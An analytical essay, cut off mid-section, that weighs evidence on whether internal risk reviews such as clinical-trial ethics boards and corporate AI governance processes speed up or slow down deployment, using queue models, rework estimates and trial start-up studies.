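# Does internal risk review speed up or slow down the deployment of technology? The empirical record

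## The claim that review speeds deployment, and how to test it

Internal risk review is a check that a product, model or study must pass before deployment, run by the organisation behind it or by someone acting on its behalf. At hospitals, an institutional review board (IRB), called an ethics committee in many countries, has long had to approve a study before doctors can try a new drug on patients. Banks ask people who did not build a quantitative model to check it, a practice called model validation. Some software companies require approval from a change advisory board, a group outside the development team, before releasing changes. Privacy reviews at internet companies and safety tests at AI developers are more recent.

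Many companies now say that internal review speeds up deployment, although it takes staff and calendar time and so might be expected to cause delay. Writing about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), the consultancy Deloitte grants that skipping guardrails may feel like a shortcut, but warns that retrofitting oversight later is probably "a slower, costlier route". The analytics company SAS gives a different reason in *AI governance isn't a constraint, it's your competitive advantage* (2025), arguing that clear rules speed up development by cutting short the debate over "should we ship this?" Sondag, a lawyer at the software company Intuit, makes the claim in her title, *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine*. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, made a more cautious claim to a US House panel, as Revell reported in *Effective AI governance doesn't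 slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (2026). Her claim that governance doesn't slow innovation is easier to defend than the claim that it speeds things up.

The opposite view is that every review step adds delay. In a letter quoted in McGregor's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, complained that big companies use the heavy process meant for their largest decisions on too many small ones, which causes "slowness, unthoughtful risk aversion" and less invention. The charge is more serious in medicine, where *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 commentary, blames slow ethics approval for a catastrophe "measured not in headlines but in absences", meaning patients whom no trial ever reached. Whether ethics review delays trials at all is disputed. Tsan, a critic of the commentary,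 answered that there is no evidence that IRB review does so, and *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* lists study after study in reply.

People with a deadline seem to agree with Bezos. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the AI decision-makers surveyed by the accounting firm EY knew of their organisation bypassing its own governance process to deploy faster. People who do this presumably expect the process to slow them down. They may be wrong about that, or they may be right about the launch date but wrong about what happens afterwards, so it matters how "speed" is defined.

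### Four clocks

Time to decision runs from the day a team submits a proposal for review to the day it gets a final answer. Time to first deployment runs from the start of the project to the technology's first real use. Time to stable deployment also runs from the start of the project, but ends when the technology is in use and no longer at risk of withdrawal or major repair for faults that review could have caught. Adoption measures how many people or organisations use a technology, and how soon.

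Review can shorten one of these times while lengthening another. Time to decision is the easiest to record and the easiest to make look better than it is. A committee that demands a fuller application will often decide faster once it has one, but applicants have already spent the time saved on preparing it, which this measure leaves out. A product that is released in a hurry and then recalled has a short time to first deployment but a long time to stable deployment. Most defenders of review have time to stable deployment in mind, but almost nobody measures it, partly because it has no natural end. A researcher has to pick a cut-off, such as a year in use without a recall, and results may depend on the choice.

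Even a clear improvement can fall outside all four. *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a study of AI assurance in ten governments by the consultancy BCG, reports that the government of New South Wales in Australia replaced a specialist risk assessment for AI projects, which could take around 40 hours to complete, with a short set of triage questions that gives a first answer in under 30 minutes. These figures cover the work of making an assessment, but not how long a project waited for its answer or whether it launched sooner.

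### Faster than what?

The claim that review speeds deployment is also incomplete until someone states what deployment with review is supposed to be faster than. People who make the claim usually conflate three comparisons, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Deployment may be faster with a clear review than with an unclear one. SAS's remark about endless shipping debates is a claim of this kind, since it praises clarity rather than review itself. The evidence for this comparison is reasonably good. DORA, a research programme on software delivery at Google, found that teams perform better when they know the steps for getting a change approved and expect to get through them in good time. BCG's interviewees said that organisations fall back on more reviews, documents and escalation when guidelines leave open what is mandatory, what evidence is enough and who decides.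 But an organisation with an unclear review could solve that problem either by clarifying the review or by abolishing it.

Whether review beats no review at all is a much harder question, and it is the one most listeners think is being answered. DORA's research favoured a clear review process, but it also found that approval by an outside board or a senior manager hurts delivery performance, and it found no evidence that more formal outside review goes with fewer failed changes. Even this doesn't compare review with no review, because DORA's recommended alternative was peer review inside the team with automated tests. Deloitte's sentence doesn't make that comparison either. It compares oversight at the start with oversight added later, so it assumes there will be oversight at some point. If no regulator, customer or journalist will ever look into a product, that assumption is false and the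 argument fails.

Review can also be compared with a ban or an improvised veto. A company with no procedure for AI tools may simply forbid them, or leave the matter to whichever lawyer or executive objects last. Any review that can end in approval is faster than that. One public-sector team told BCG about a prototype AI assistant that worked well but then had to pass overlapping privacy, legal, procurement and executive approvals, with no single view of who had authority to make the final decision. Nobody had banned it, but the effect must have felt similar. This is probably the realistic comparison for many organisations. However, the time saved is time that the organisation had itself been wasting, and employees sometimes get around bans. *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software,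 in which 33% of business decision-makers had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes did not arrive quickly enough. Where that happens, review has to be compared with unofficial use, which is very fast.

### How review could save time

Review saves time most directly when teams know what their reviewers want. Teams that do not know will guess, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says drug sponsors do, and then either prepare material that nobody needed or have to come back with what was missing. According to BCG, one Australian agency counted 71 points at which different internal teams asked projects for the same or nearly the same information. Writing the requirements down once would save much of that work. But review created all of that work, so the saving is evidence only that clear review is better than unclear review.

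Review might also speed deployment by increasing buyers' trust. Curtis Wilson, a data scientist at the security company Black Duck, argues in Security Boulevard's *CSA Study* that trust is a greater obstacle to AI adoption than regulation, and that people are more likely to use systems they believe were developed responsibly. Credo AI advertises 40% shorter sales cycles for firms that can show proof of governance (Sanders 2026, *AI Governance*), but this figure should be treated with caution because the company sells governance software. If the effect is real, review speeds adoption because customers spend less time checking the product themselves, although the first release comes no sooner and perhaps later.

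Avoiding rework is the argument that could justify review even over no review at all. Rework means redoing a job because a problem came to light late or someone misunderstood a requirement. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks to build and, without review, has a 25% risk of a fault that surfaces after release and takes 40 weeks to repair. The expected time to stable deployment is 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 weeks. A review that takes 4 weeks and cuts the risk to 5% reduces the expected time to 20 + 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 26 weeks. The review delays first deployment from week 20 to week 24 but brings stable deployment forward by 4 weeks on average.

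The average hides who gains, though.

| Kind of project | Share | Weeks to stable deployment without review | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound from the start | 75% | 20 | 24 |
| Faulty, and review catches the fault | 20% | 60 | 24 |
| Faulty, and review misses the fault | 5% | 60 | 64 |
| Average | | 30 | 26 |

Four in five projects lose 4 weeks to review, while the fifth gains 36. A product manager with a sound project correctly sees the review as only a delay, while an executive responsible for fifty projects sees the portfolio finish earlier. Most people surveyed will therefore truthfully say that review slowed them down, even where it saves time overall. OneTrust's survey found that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year at 96% of organisations, but this is about as consistent with useful review as with useless review.

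The example also assumes that a fault caught in review takes no extra time to fix. If the early repair takes *e* weeks, the expected time with review is 26 + 0.2*e*, which reaches 30 when *e* is 20. So the review saves time only if repair before release takes less than half as long as repair after it. If early and late repairs take equally long, the review adds 4 weeks to the expected time.

Software engineers have long believed that a fault takes far more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested this belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, with 47,376 logged defects. Developers had recorded the phase in which each fault arose, the phase in which it was removed and how many minutes the repair took. For faults introduced during design, the median repair took 11 minutes at the design review and 13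 minutes at system test. For faults in the requirements, it took 13 minutes at the requirements review and 33 at integration testing, but repair times varied so widely that this difference was not statistically significant. Across all the combinations of phases, the one notable increase was threefold, compared with increases of 37 to 250 times in the classic charts.

Menzies and colleagues traced the citations for the rule about late fixes and found that nearly all led back to one 1981 textbook and related work, based on data from large 1970s systems that nobody can now re-examine. Later support was thin, and some of it came from opinion surveys. Yet in their own small poll of working engineers, the rule was the most strongly held of eleven common beliefs.

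This result means the software rule can't be cited as settled fact, but it does not refute the rework argument. The data end before delivery, the median project lasted only two months, and every team used the same disciplined method, one promoted by the employer of two of the paper's four authors. The faults that risk review exists to catch, such as an unlawful use of personal data or a dangerous side effect, do most of their harm after release, when repair can mean a recall or a lawsuit. IBM and Toshiba staff at an earlier workshop reported that fixes after delivery cost more than a hundred times as much as early ones on large projects, but they supplied no raw data. The whole argument therefore depends on the ratio of late to early repair time, which remains mostly a matter of judgement for privacy, safety and ethics faults.

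### How review could cost time

A proposal in review usually spends most of its time waiting for someone to review it. *Six Myths of Product Development* (Harvard Business Review, 2012) describes a drug company whose scientists waited three to four months for animal tests that took a little more than a week to perform. The testing department's managers judged it by how fully it used its resources, so it kept itself busy, and new requests had to wait in a queue.

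The simplest model of a queue shows why. Cases arrive at random, one reviewer handles them, and some take longer than others by chance. The average time in review, waiting included, is

time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of cases that the reviewer could finish in a week of uninterrupted work. Let capacity be 10, so that the review itself takes a tenth of a week, or half a working day.

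| Cases arriving per week | Average time in review | Average number of cases in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.18 weeks | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.8 | 5 weeks | 49 |

Increasing arrivals from 9 cases a week to 9.8, a rise of 9%, makes the wait five times as long, because reviewers can't save idle time for later. If no case comes in on Monday, the reviewer can't use those free hours on Thursday, when four cases arrive together. Near full load, the reviewer has too few free hours to clear these clusters. At 10 or more arrivals a week, the queue grows without limit.

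*Six Myths* makes the same point when it says that 5% more work can take 100% longer. In this simple queue, that happens at a load of about 91%. One of its authors surveyed executives and found that the average product-development manager runs staff at more than 98% of capacity, the bottom row of the table. The animal-testing wait is some twelve to sixteen times as long as the test, which corresponds in the model to a load of between 90% and 95%. Real review offices have several reviewers, urgent cases and seasonal rushes, so this formula can't give their exact waits in weeks, but the steep rise near full load holds far more generally.

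The top row shows what happens if half of the 9 weekly cases no longer need review. Sorting proposals by risk, so that low-risk ones get a light check or none, is called risk tiering. In the model, it cuts the average time in review for the remaining cases from one week to 0.18 weeks, which explains why reformers like it so much. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the exempt cases are likely to be the easy ones and the reviewer gets through fewer hard cases in a week. If the reviewer can handle 7 hard cases a week, their average time in review is 1/(7 − 4.5), or 0.4 weeks, still less than half of what it was. BCG reports that Japan's government made a change of this kind when it replaced blanket preapproval of AI uses with notification for low-risk tools and central review for high-risk ones. A senior German official described the alternative to BCG as a regime that governs basic,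 low-risk uses "to within an inch of their lives".

Delays also add up when reviews happen one after another. A project that has to clear legal, privacy and security review in turn, at an average of a week each, takes three weeks on average. If it goes to all three at once, it takes about 1.8 weeks in the simple model, which is the average time of the slowest of three independent queues. Reviewing in series spares later reviewers the work when an earlier one rejects the project, so it makes sense where rejections are common, but they may well be rare in company reviews.

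When approval is slow, teams ask for it less often. Each submission involves paperwork and waiting regardless of its size, so teams save up changes and submit them in one large batch. DORA found that heavyweight approval is associated with larger and less frequent releases, which disrupt the running system more when they go wrong. An organisation that responds to these failures by adding approval steps will lengthen the delays and enlarge the batches again. Review then adds time on both deployment clocks, because it delays the first release and makes a later repair more likely.

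The remaining problem is the reviewers' incentives. Reviewers get blamed when they approve something that harms identifiable people, but seldom when they hold up something useful, because the people who would have benefited rarely learn of it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay by critics of the agency, bases its argument on this asymmetry. Its best evidence is a story from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor accepted the data but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

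That is one man's recollection, quoted by people who already agreed with him, and it concerns a government regulator. The asymmetry is presumably weaker inside a company, where reviewers work alongside the colleagues they are delaying, for an employer that loses money by waiting. It still exists, because somebody's name is on the sign-off when a launch goes wrong. BCG's interviewers heard that reviewers who are unsure what AI can do tend to class it as high risk by default, as one would expect of people in that position.

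### What counts as evidence

Review can speed deployment in some ways and slow it in others, so only measurement can settle the net effect, and some measurements are much better evidence than others. The best test is an experiment that randomly assigns proposals to two forms of review and compares how long they take to reach deployment. Few organisations will let proposals skip a risk check at random, so experimenters can more easily vary the form of a review than remove it. The strongest evidence will therefore probably compare clear review with unclear review, while the evidence comparing review with no review will be weaker.

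Before-and-after studies compare the same organisation on either side of a reform, as with the New South Wales triage. They can overstate the reform's effect, because organisations tend to reform a review when it is at its worst, and an unusually bad backlog would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway. Other things that change in the same months can also affect the result. A comparison group that did not reform helps a great deal with both problems.

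Records of elapsed time reliably show how long reviews took, often for thousands of cases, but not how much the reviews delayed deployment. A six-week review causes no delay if it runs alongside eight weeks of other necessary preparation. The records also don't show what would have happened without the review.

Correlational surveys, which ask many organisations about their processes and results and look for patterns, rank below these. DORA's findings are among the more careful examples. Surveys and usage figures from companies that sell governance products rank lowest. This order is a rule of thumb, and a large, honestly kept set of records can be better evidence than a tiny experiment.

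The most striking figure in the debate comes from the weakest kind of evidence. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) states that companies using AI governance put over 12 times more AI projects into production. The report uses data from Databricks' own platform, and Databricks sells the governance tools in question. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the comparison is with the average firm, and that the figures, which come from more than 20,000 Databricks customers, cannot be generalized statistically to all enterprises.

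Suppose that those tools had no effect on speed, and that firms bought them once they had two dozen AI projects to keep track of. Firms with the tools would then have 24 projects or more, firms without them might have 2, and the ratio would be 12. This would be reverse causation, in which successful deployment leads firms to build review processes. Selection can produce the same ratio. Large, rich companies with many engineers deploy more AI and also buy more governance software, and neither need cause the other. The figure also counts projects and doesn't measure how long each one took, so a firm could have twelve times as many projects in production and have taken longer over each of them.

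The same doubts apply to more modest figures. According to Security Boulevard, a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Google Cloud found that organisations with formal governance were twice as likely to adopt AI agents. Zapier, which sells automation software, reached the opposite conclusion after surveying 200 technical staff and leaders. Its report, *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, calls governance the biggest barrier to AI transformation across an organisation and lists manual reviews and central approval boards among the causes. Both findings favour the products their sponsors sell. EconoTimes reviewed recent surveys by IBM, OneTrust, EY and KPMG and noted that none of them shows that governance itself speeds deployment.

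Survivorship bias is harder to spot because it comes from missing cases. BCG's interviewees worried less about slow projects than about worthwhile ones that teams abandoned because the approval process looked too hard. Those projects are missing from the data on approval times, so the average covers only proposals whose owners saw the review through, and review looks faster than it was. Survivorship can also make skipping review look better than it was, because people remember the unreviewed product that launched in a month and dominated its market but forget the ones that launched just as fast and disappeared.

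### When delay is the purpose

Some reviews are slow by design. In the letter that McGregor quotes, Bezos said companies should make irreversible decisions slowly and after wide consultation, but make reversible ones much faster. He criticized companies that treat reversible decisions as if they were irreversible. A later Amazon letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, turns this into a rule against using one process for every decision and calls reversible decisions two-way doors. A company can switch off a new website feature within hours, but it cannot take back a drug that a patient has swallowed or an AI model whose files the public has downloaded.

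For decisions of that sort, waiting is itself useful because side effects, test results and second thoughts take time to appear. Critics of the FDA fairly reply that waiting also kills people if the drug works, and that a regulator that counts only the harm from bad approvals will wait too long. Both sides are weighing one harm against another, and the number of weeks is only one input. A trial that an ethics committee rightly refuses never reaches first deployment, so a table of deployment times omits this benefit of review.

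## Ethics review of clinical trials: how much time it takes

Ethics review of medical research became compulsory in the United States about half a century ago, in response to scandal. In the Tuskegee study, Public Health Service doctors watched Black men with syphilis go untreated for decades. After the press exposed the study, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their review board, describes what followed. The Belmont Report set out the ethical principles of research in 1979. In 1981 the FDA began to require review by an institutional review board (IRB) for every trial of the products it regulates, including privately funded ones. In 1991 fifteen federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule.

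An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and at least one member must have no other tie to the institution. According to Hyman (2007), in *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards*, the members must judge whether the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and whether the choice of subjects is fair, but his list of criteria does not include speed.

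Federal enforcement has made IRBs more cautious. After several research scandals in the late 1990s, including the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial, federal officials suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities. According to IFP, the inspectors mainly checked whether boards had documented each step properly, and universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff. A university could now lose its federal funding over a missing form but faced little penalty for approving a study late.

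### From protocol to first patient

IRBs sort research by risk into three levels of review. Research such as an anonymous survey can be exempt, in which case the office only checks that it qualifies. Expedited review covers studies of no more than minimal risk, such as those that take a small blood sample. Anything riskier goes to a meeting of the full board, as do all trials that test a treatment. The lighter levels can therefore help a clinical trial only indirectly, by leaving reviewers more time for it.

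Researchers first write a protocol that sets out whom they will recruit, what they will do to them and how they will measure the result. Besides the IRB's review, the protocol may need what hospitals call ancillary reviews. A scientific committee judges the design, a biosafety committee checks hazards such as engineered viruses, and staff may do a coverage analysis to determine which costs the hospital can bill to Medicare or another insurer. IRB staff check the application for gaps and assign it to a committee, which typically meets once a month. The committee often asks for changes, and may ask for more after the researchers revise the protocol. Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process* describes a study of 33 protocols in which some reviewers raised problems at the second or third return that they had missed the first time.

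Before a trial can start, it needs a signed contract between the hospital and the trial's sponsor as well as ethics approval. The doctors then have to find a patient who is eligible and willing. Later changes to the protocol also need approval. At the Mount Sinai medical school in New York, changes that needed the full board took a median of 42 days in the third quarter of 2025.

### How long the reviews take

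Recent review times differ widely between institutions. Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) gives a median of 60 days for a first full-board review and 36 for an expedited one. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives a median of 22 days for full-board reviews a year later. That figure is based on only nine reviews, which took between 1 and 109 days, so a full board can decide within about three weeks but may take much longer. Boston's expedited reviews took a median of 5 days, and its exempt reviews, the lightest level, took 7.

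Boston University also asks researchers about the review process. In 91% of responses from the first half of 2026, researchers agreed that the review time was acceptable given the details of the protocol. However, most of the university's reviews are exempt or expedited, and a researcher whose survey study was cleared in a week has little reason to object to the review time.

Reported review times depend heavily on when counting starts and whether they include time the application spends with the researchers. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in ethics review, including 32 days back with the researchers. Preparation can take longer than the review itself. In a hospital improvement study at 14 sites, described in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens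 and Puga, 2013), local investigators took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and the IRBs took 14 days to approve them. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations may explain the slow submissions. If so, the review process caused some of the delay before the IRBs received the applications.

A short time to decision can be misleading. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports that approval of a genetics project took between 11 and 90 business days, depending on the site. The site with the quickest approval had already spent several years discussing the protocol with its IRB's leaders.

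Critics of IRBs sometimes make the opposite mistake and count time spent on other steps as review time. Pearce's *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, part of his dispute with Tsan, cites a median of 216 days from a study's kickoff call to approval by a central IRB, and 784 days from a stroke trial's first submission to a regulator to the opening of a site. The 216 days include the time researchers spent preparing to apply, and the 784 days include everything that had to happen before the site could open.

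### Why some reviews are slower than others

Review boards can treat identical studies very differently. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that when the nurse researcher Larson and her colleagues took one study to many hospitals, the application forms ranged from one to 31 pages. One hospital's review took more than nine months. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, which gathered evidence from 52 studies, found that boards given the same protocol sometimes asked for conflicting revisions. Differences in risk can't explain this variation, because the boards in each case were reviewing the same study.

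The most detailed study of the causes, *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017), analysed 807 drug and device trials at five University of California campuses. The heads of the campuses' IRBs helped design the study, which included only trials both submitted and approved during 2014. It distinguished between administrative review, which runs from submission until staff send the file to a committee, and committee review, which runs from the committee's first look until its approval.

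Offices with more protocols per staff member took longer, as the queue model predicts, and those with a larger share of professionally certified staff were faster. There was weaker evidence that administrative review was faster where committees met more often. Accreditation of the whole programme, which takes an institution much effort, made no detectable difference to speed.

The number of ancillary reviews had the strongest association with total time. At three campuses, 15% of trials needed three or more ancillary reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. All five campuses belong to one university and share its policies, and the gap remained when the researchers looked only at large late-stage trials run at several sites. The researchers suspect that staff at the two slower campuses interpret the shared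 policies differently. They propose adding worked examples to the policies so that staff can tell when the IRB may settle a question without sending it to another committee.

Review times also varied between committees. Among those late-stage trials, 3 of the 15 committees handled 30% of the studies but produced 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews. Their median review time was 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other 12. Caligiuri and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including heavy caseloads, members who ask for more information because they don't know the medical field, and members who compete to find errors. They didn't test these explanations.

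The median total time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third. Caligiuri and colleagues credit the monthly feedback they gave to IRB directors, but part of the fall comes from how trials entered the sample. A trial submitted in January had almost a year to be approved and included, while one submitted in late September had about three months. (The quarters must refer to submission dates, because a trial submitted and approved within the same quarter could not have taken 103 days.) Slow reviews from the later months are therefore missing, and the median would have fallen somewhat even if reviews had not become faster. The feedback may still have helped, but the size of its effect is unknown.

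The California study can support comparisons between forms of review, such as a well-staffed office and an overloaded one, but only as correlations. It can't show how fast trials would open without ethics review, because US law doesn't allow trials of regulated drugs and devices to skip it. The other measurements can't show this either. They all record how long a review took, and how much that delayed the trial depends on what else the hospital was waiting for.

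### How many of those days delay the trial

When David Dilts, a management researcher at Vanderbilt University, set out to find what held up cancer trials, almost everyone told him it was the institutional review board (IRB). His team mapped more than 110 steps in opening a trial at Vanderbilt's cancer centre, then timed the process using dated records from more than 200 protocols handled between January 2001 and June 2005. *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials* (2009) reports that the median trial took 171 days to open. The IRB process took a median of 47 days, scientific review 70 and contracts 78.5.

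Dilts judged that fewer than a third of the IRB's steps added value, and gave the example of staff at one organisation who might spend a day photocopying protocols and stuffing them into envelopes. But he concluded that halving the IRB's time would cut the time to open a study by far less than half.

The three medians add up to 195.5 days, but the median trial took 171 days, which suggests that some of the work overlapped. How much time the IRB review added depends on how it overlapped with the other work. The table treats each median as a fixed duration and ignores every other step.

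| Order of the work | Days to open with the IRB | Days without it | Added by the IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific review, then IRB, then contract | 195.5 | 148.5 | 47 |
| Scientific review, then IRB, with the contract alongside both | 117 | 78.5 | 38.5 |
| Scientific review, then IRB and contract together | 148.5 | 148.5 | 0 |
| All three at once | 78.5 | 78.5 | 0 |

The same 47-day review can therefore delay a trial by 47 days or not at all. In the last two rows, abolishing the IRB would not open the trial any sooner. But real steps vary in length, so the IRB will sometimes finish last even when the steps run in parallel.

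In *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance*, Goyal, Schibler and colleagues (2021) examined nine large cardiovascular trials that enrolled patients between 2004 and 2017 at about 2,000 North American sites. The median time from receiving the final protocol was 132 days to regulatory approval, 143 to a signed contract, 171 to being ready to enrol (coincidentally the same as at Vanderbilt) and 255 to enrolling the first patient. "Regulatory approval" here means ethics approval plus the paperwork needed to ship the drug, and it includes the time spent preparing the application, so 132 days overstates the time the IRB itself took.

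About half of the sites signed their contract before they had regulatory approval, then waited a median of 30 more days for the approval. The others had approval first and waited a median of 46 more days for the contract. Assuming both processes started when the protocol arrived, sites that were waiting for a contract would open no sooner if approval were instantaneous. The rest would open when they signed, typically 30 days sooner, for an average saving of about 15 days across all sites. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because a quarter of the sites waiting for approval waited more than 63 days, but it would still be far below 132 days.

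That estimate doesn't hold for sites that handled the contract and the approval one after the other. Goyal and colleagues say many institutions do this to avoid spending money on a contract for a trial that may not be approved, or on an application for a trial that may not get a contract. If a hospital starts negotiating only after approval, every day of the approval process delays the trial's opening. The data show when each process finished but not when it started, so the delay due to regulatory approval could be anything from about two weeks, if all sites worked in parallel, to several months at a site that sought approval first.

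Norman Goldfarb, who edited a journal on clinical research practice, disagreed with Dilts and argued that each process can slow the other. A site that has just missed an IRB meeting and must wait four weeks for the next one has no reason to rush its contract, and a site that expects contracts to take months has no reason to rush its ethics application. A faster IRB might therefore also speed up contracts, in which case the calculation above understates the gain. Goldfarb also cited figures from the research company Quintiles in which, unlike at Vanderbilt, the regulatory process took longer than contracts. In one month of 2007, sites with a local IRB took 157 days over the regulatory process and 121 over contracts. One month is weak evidence, but Vanderbilt is only one cancer centre, and which process takes longer may well differ between hospitals.

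Dilts had a plausible explanation for the IRB's bad reputation. Investigators have to answer the IRB's comments themselves, while lawyers and administrators negotiate the contract out of their sight, so investigators remember the IRB's delay.

### The argument that delay costs lives

If a treatment works, every month before doctors adopt it costs some patients their lives. Whitney and Schneider, a physician and a law professor, tried to put a number on this using ISIS-2, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs and aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Hunter, who disagrees with them, sets out the calculation:

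lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in death rate × months of delay × rise in use

Multiplying 19,633 eligible US patients a month by 5.6 deaths prevented per hundred patients treated, a delay of eight months and a 75-point rise in the share of patients who got the treatment gives about 6,600 deaths. Whitney and Schneider's figure is 6,538, and the difference presumably comes from rounding. The formula assumes that the delay pushed back the whole spread of the treatment by eight months, including the later years in which most doctors took it up.

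The length of the delay is the weakest input to the estimate. American rules required detailed written consent, while British doctors could tell their patients much less. American hospitals enrolled far fewer people. Whitney and Schneider calculated that the trial would have filled its places eight months sooner if the United States had recruited as many patients a month as Britain. Matching Britain's rate per head of population would have saved 20 months, which raises the estimate to more than 16,000 lives. Both estimates assume that the consent rules caused the whole difference in recruitment.

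The estimate concerns the harm from a consent requirement, and none of the eight months was spent waiting for an IRB, yet IFP cites it in a passage about the harm from slow IRB reviews. Hunter makes the related objection that researchers should obtain informed consent whether or not a committee requires it, so the time it takes should not be attributed to the committee. He accepts that procedural waiting should be, and shows that the same formula applied to New South Wales's 77 days would give 2,087 deaths for a trial like ISIS-2.

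Few trials are like ISIS-2, which tested cheap treatments for a very common emergency and found a large benefit. Many trials find no benefit, and delaying those leads to no loss of life, as Hunter points out. Christie and colleagues avoided relying on an exceptional trial by starting from the general improvement in Australian cancer survival, which saves about 360 lives a year. They attributed the loss of a sixth of those lives, or 60 a year, to a two-month ethics review. This is a better method for judging review time, but it assumes that all the improvement comes from research that Australian committees delay, and that each day of review postpones the results by a day. The second assumption can be badly wrong where the review runs alongside contract negotiations.

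Hunter also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research, and presumably the number of lives it saves, stays roughly the same. This is less convincing, because if review delays every trial by two months, a researcher may still complete one trial a year, but each result arrives two months later and patients go without the treatment in the meantime. Deaths from unnecessary waiting are a real harm, and Hunter grants that some may occur, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

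### What review prevents

Defenders of IRBs reply that review also saves people, by stopping or changing studies that would have harmed them. The best evidence for this is indirect. Hunter cites a study of letters explaining ethics committees' decisions, from which one can infer that the harms they prevented were mostly relatively minor. This inference depends on agreeing with the committees' judgments, which can be disputed. When a New Zealand committee imposed tougher conditions on an international study than committees abroad did, the researchers considered it overzealous. Hunter replies that it may have been the only committee to notice the risks, and the facts of the case aren't enough to determine which view is right.

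A count of harms prevented would also need to include studies that researchers never proposed because they knew a board would refuse them. These might include one like the Tuskegee syphilis study, but there are no decision letters from which to count them.

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections had assessed how well IRB reviews protect research subjects. The two agencies inspect boards for compliance with regulations, not for how well they protect subjects, and they inspect few of the roughly 2,300 boards they oversee. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year between 2010 and 2021. The FDA later calculated that a routine inspection of every board once every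 five years would require about three times as many inspections as it carries out.

GAO acknowledged that effectiveness is hard to evaluate, because nobody has a validated measure of it and IRBs share the job of protecting subjects with sponsors, investigators and others. It recommended that the agencies bring experts together to examine possible measures and use whichever were appropriate. Examples included mock protocols that test what a board notices, audits of a board's meetings by other boards, and surveys of research participants. The agencies held several meetings with experts, including a public one in October 2024 at which a panel discussed four approaches. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, although the health department has not adopted a new way to measure whether IRBs work.

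## Attempts to speed up trial review: single boards, deadlines and clearer requirements

A trial that recruits patients at forty hospitals may need forty ethics boards to approve the same protocol, and any of them can ask for changes that the others don't want. One remedy is to let a single board decide for all forty. Since 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required this for the multisite studies it funds, and in January 2020 the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to other federally funded multisite research. The FDA proposed a matching rule for the trials it regulates in September 2022. It had not published a final rule by June 2026, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States*, a report on a meeting that the biotechnology industry's trade group paid for. A company's drug trial can therefore still go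 through a separate review at every hospital.

A hospital cedes its review to another board by signing a reliance agreement, in which it accepts that board's decision. SMART IRB, an NIH-supported platform, offers a standard agreement so that lawyers need not negotiate a new one for each study. Some local work remains. *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials* (Hillery, Majkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which the hospital's research protection office first agrees to rely on the outside board and gives any local approvals. The single board then approves the hospital's team and its version of the consent form. This arrangement replaces many full reviews with one full review and many smaller ones, so it saves time only if the smaller reviews are quick.

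### One board instead of many

American evidence for single boards usually comes from INVESTED, an NIH-funded trial that compared two influenza vaccine formulations in patients at high cardiovascular risk and piloted SMART IRB. IFP reports that hospitals ceding their review got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121. These hospitals also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work, because the procedure was new to their staff. IFP writes that every institution except the central one ceded its review, so it is unclear which hospitals took 121 days. If they were hospitals that kept their own review, they may have been slower anyway, since hospitals that sign agreements readily may also do other paperwork quickly. But some hospitals signed the agreement and still carried out parts of their own review, so ceding review fully might have saved more time.

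A European comparison seems to show the opposite. CENTER-TBI, an observational study of traumatic brain injury, sent one protocol to the boards responsible for 66 hospitals in 18 countries. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues found in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (2020) that hospitals in countries with central review waited a median of 138 days for permission to start, compared with 50 days in countries with only local review. But "central" covered three arrangements with very different results.

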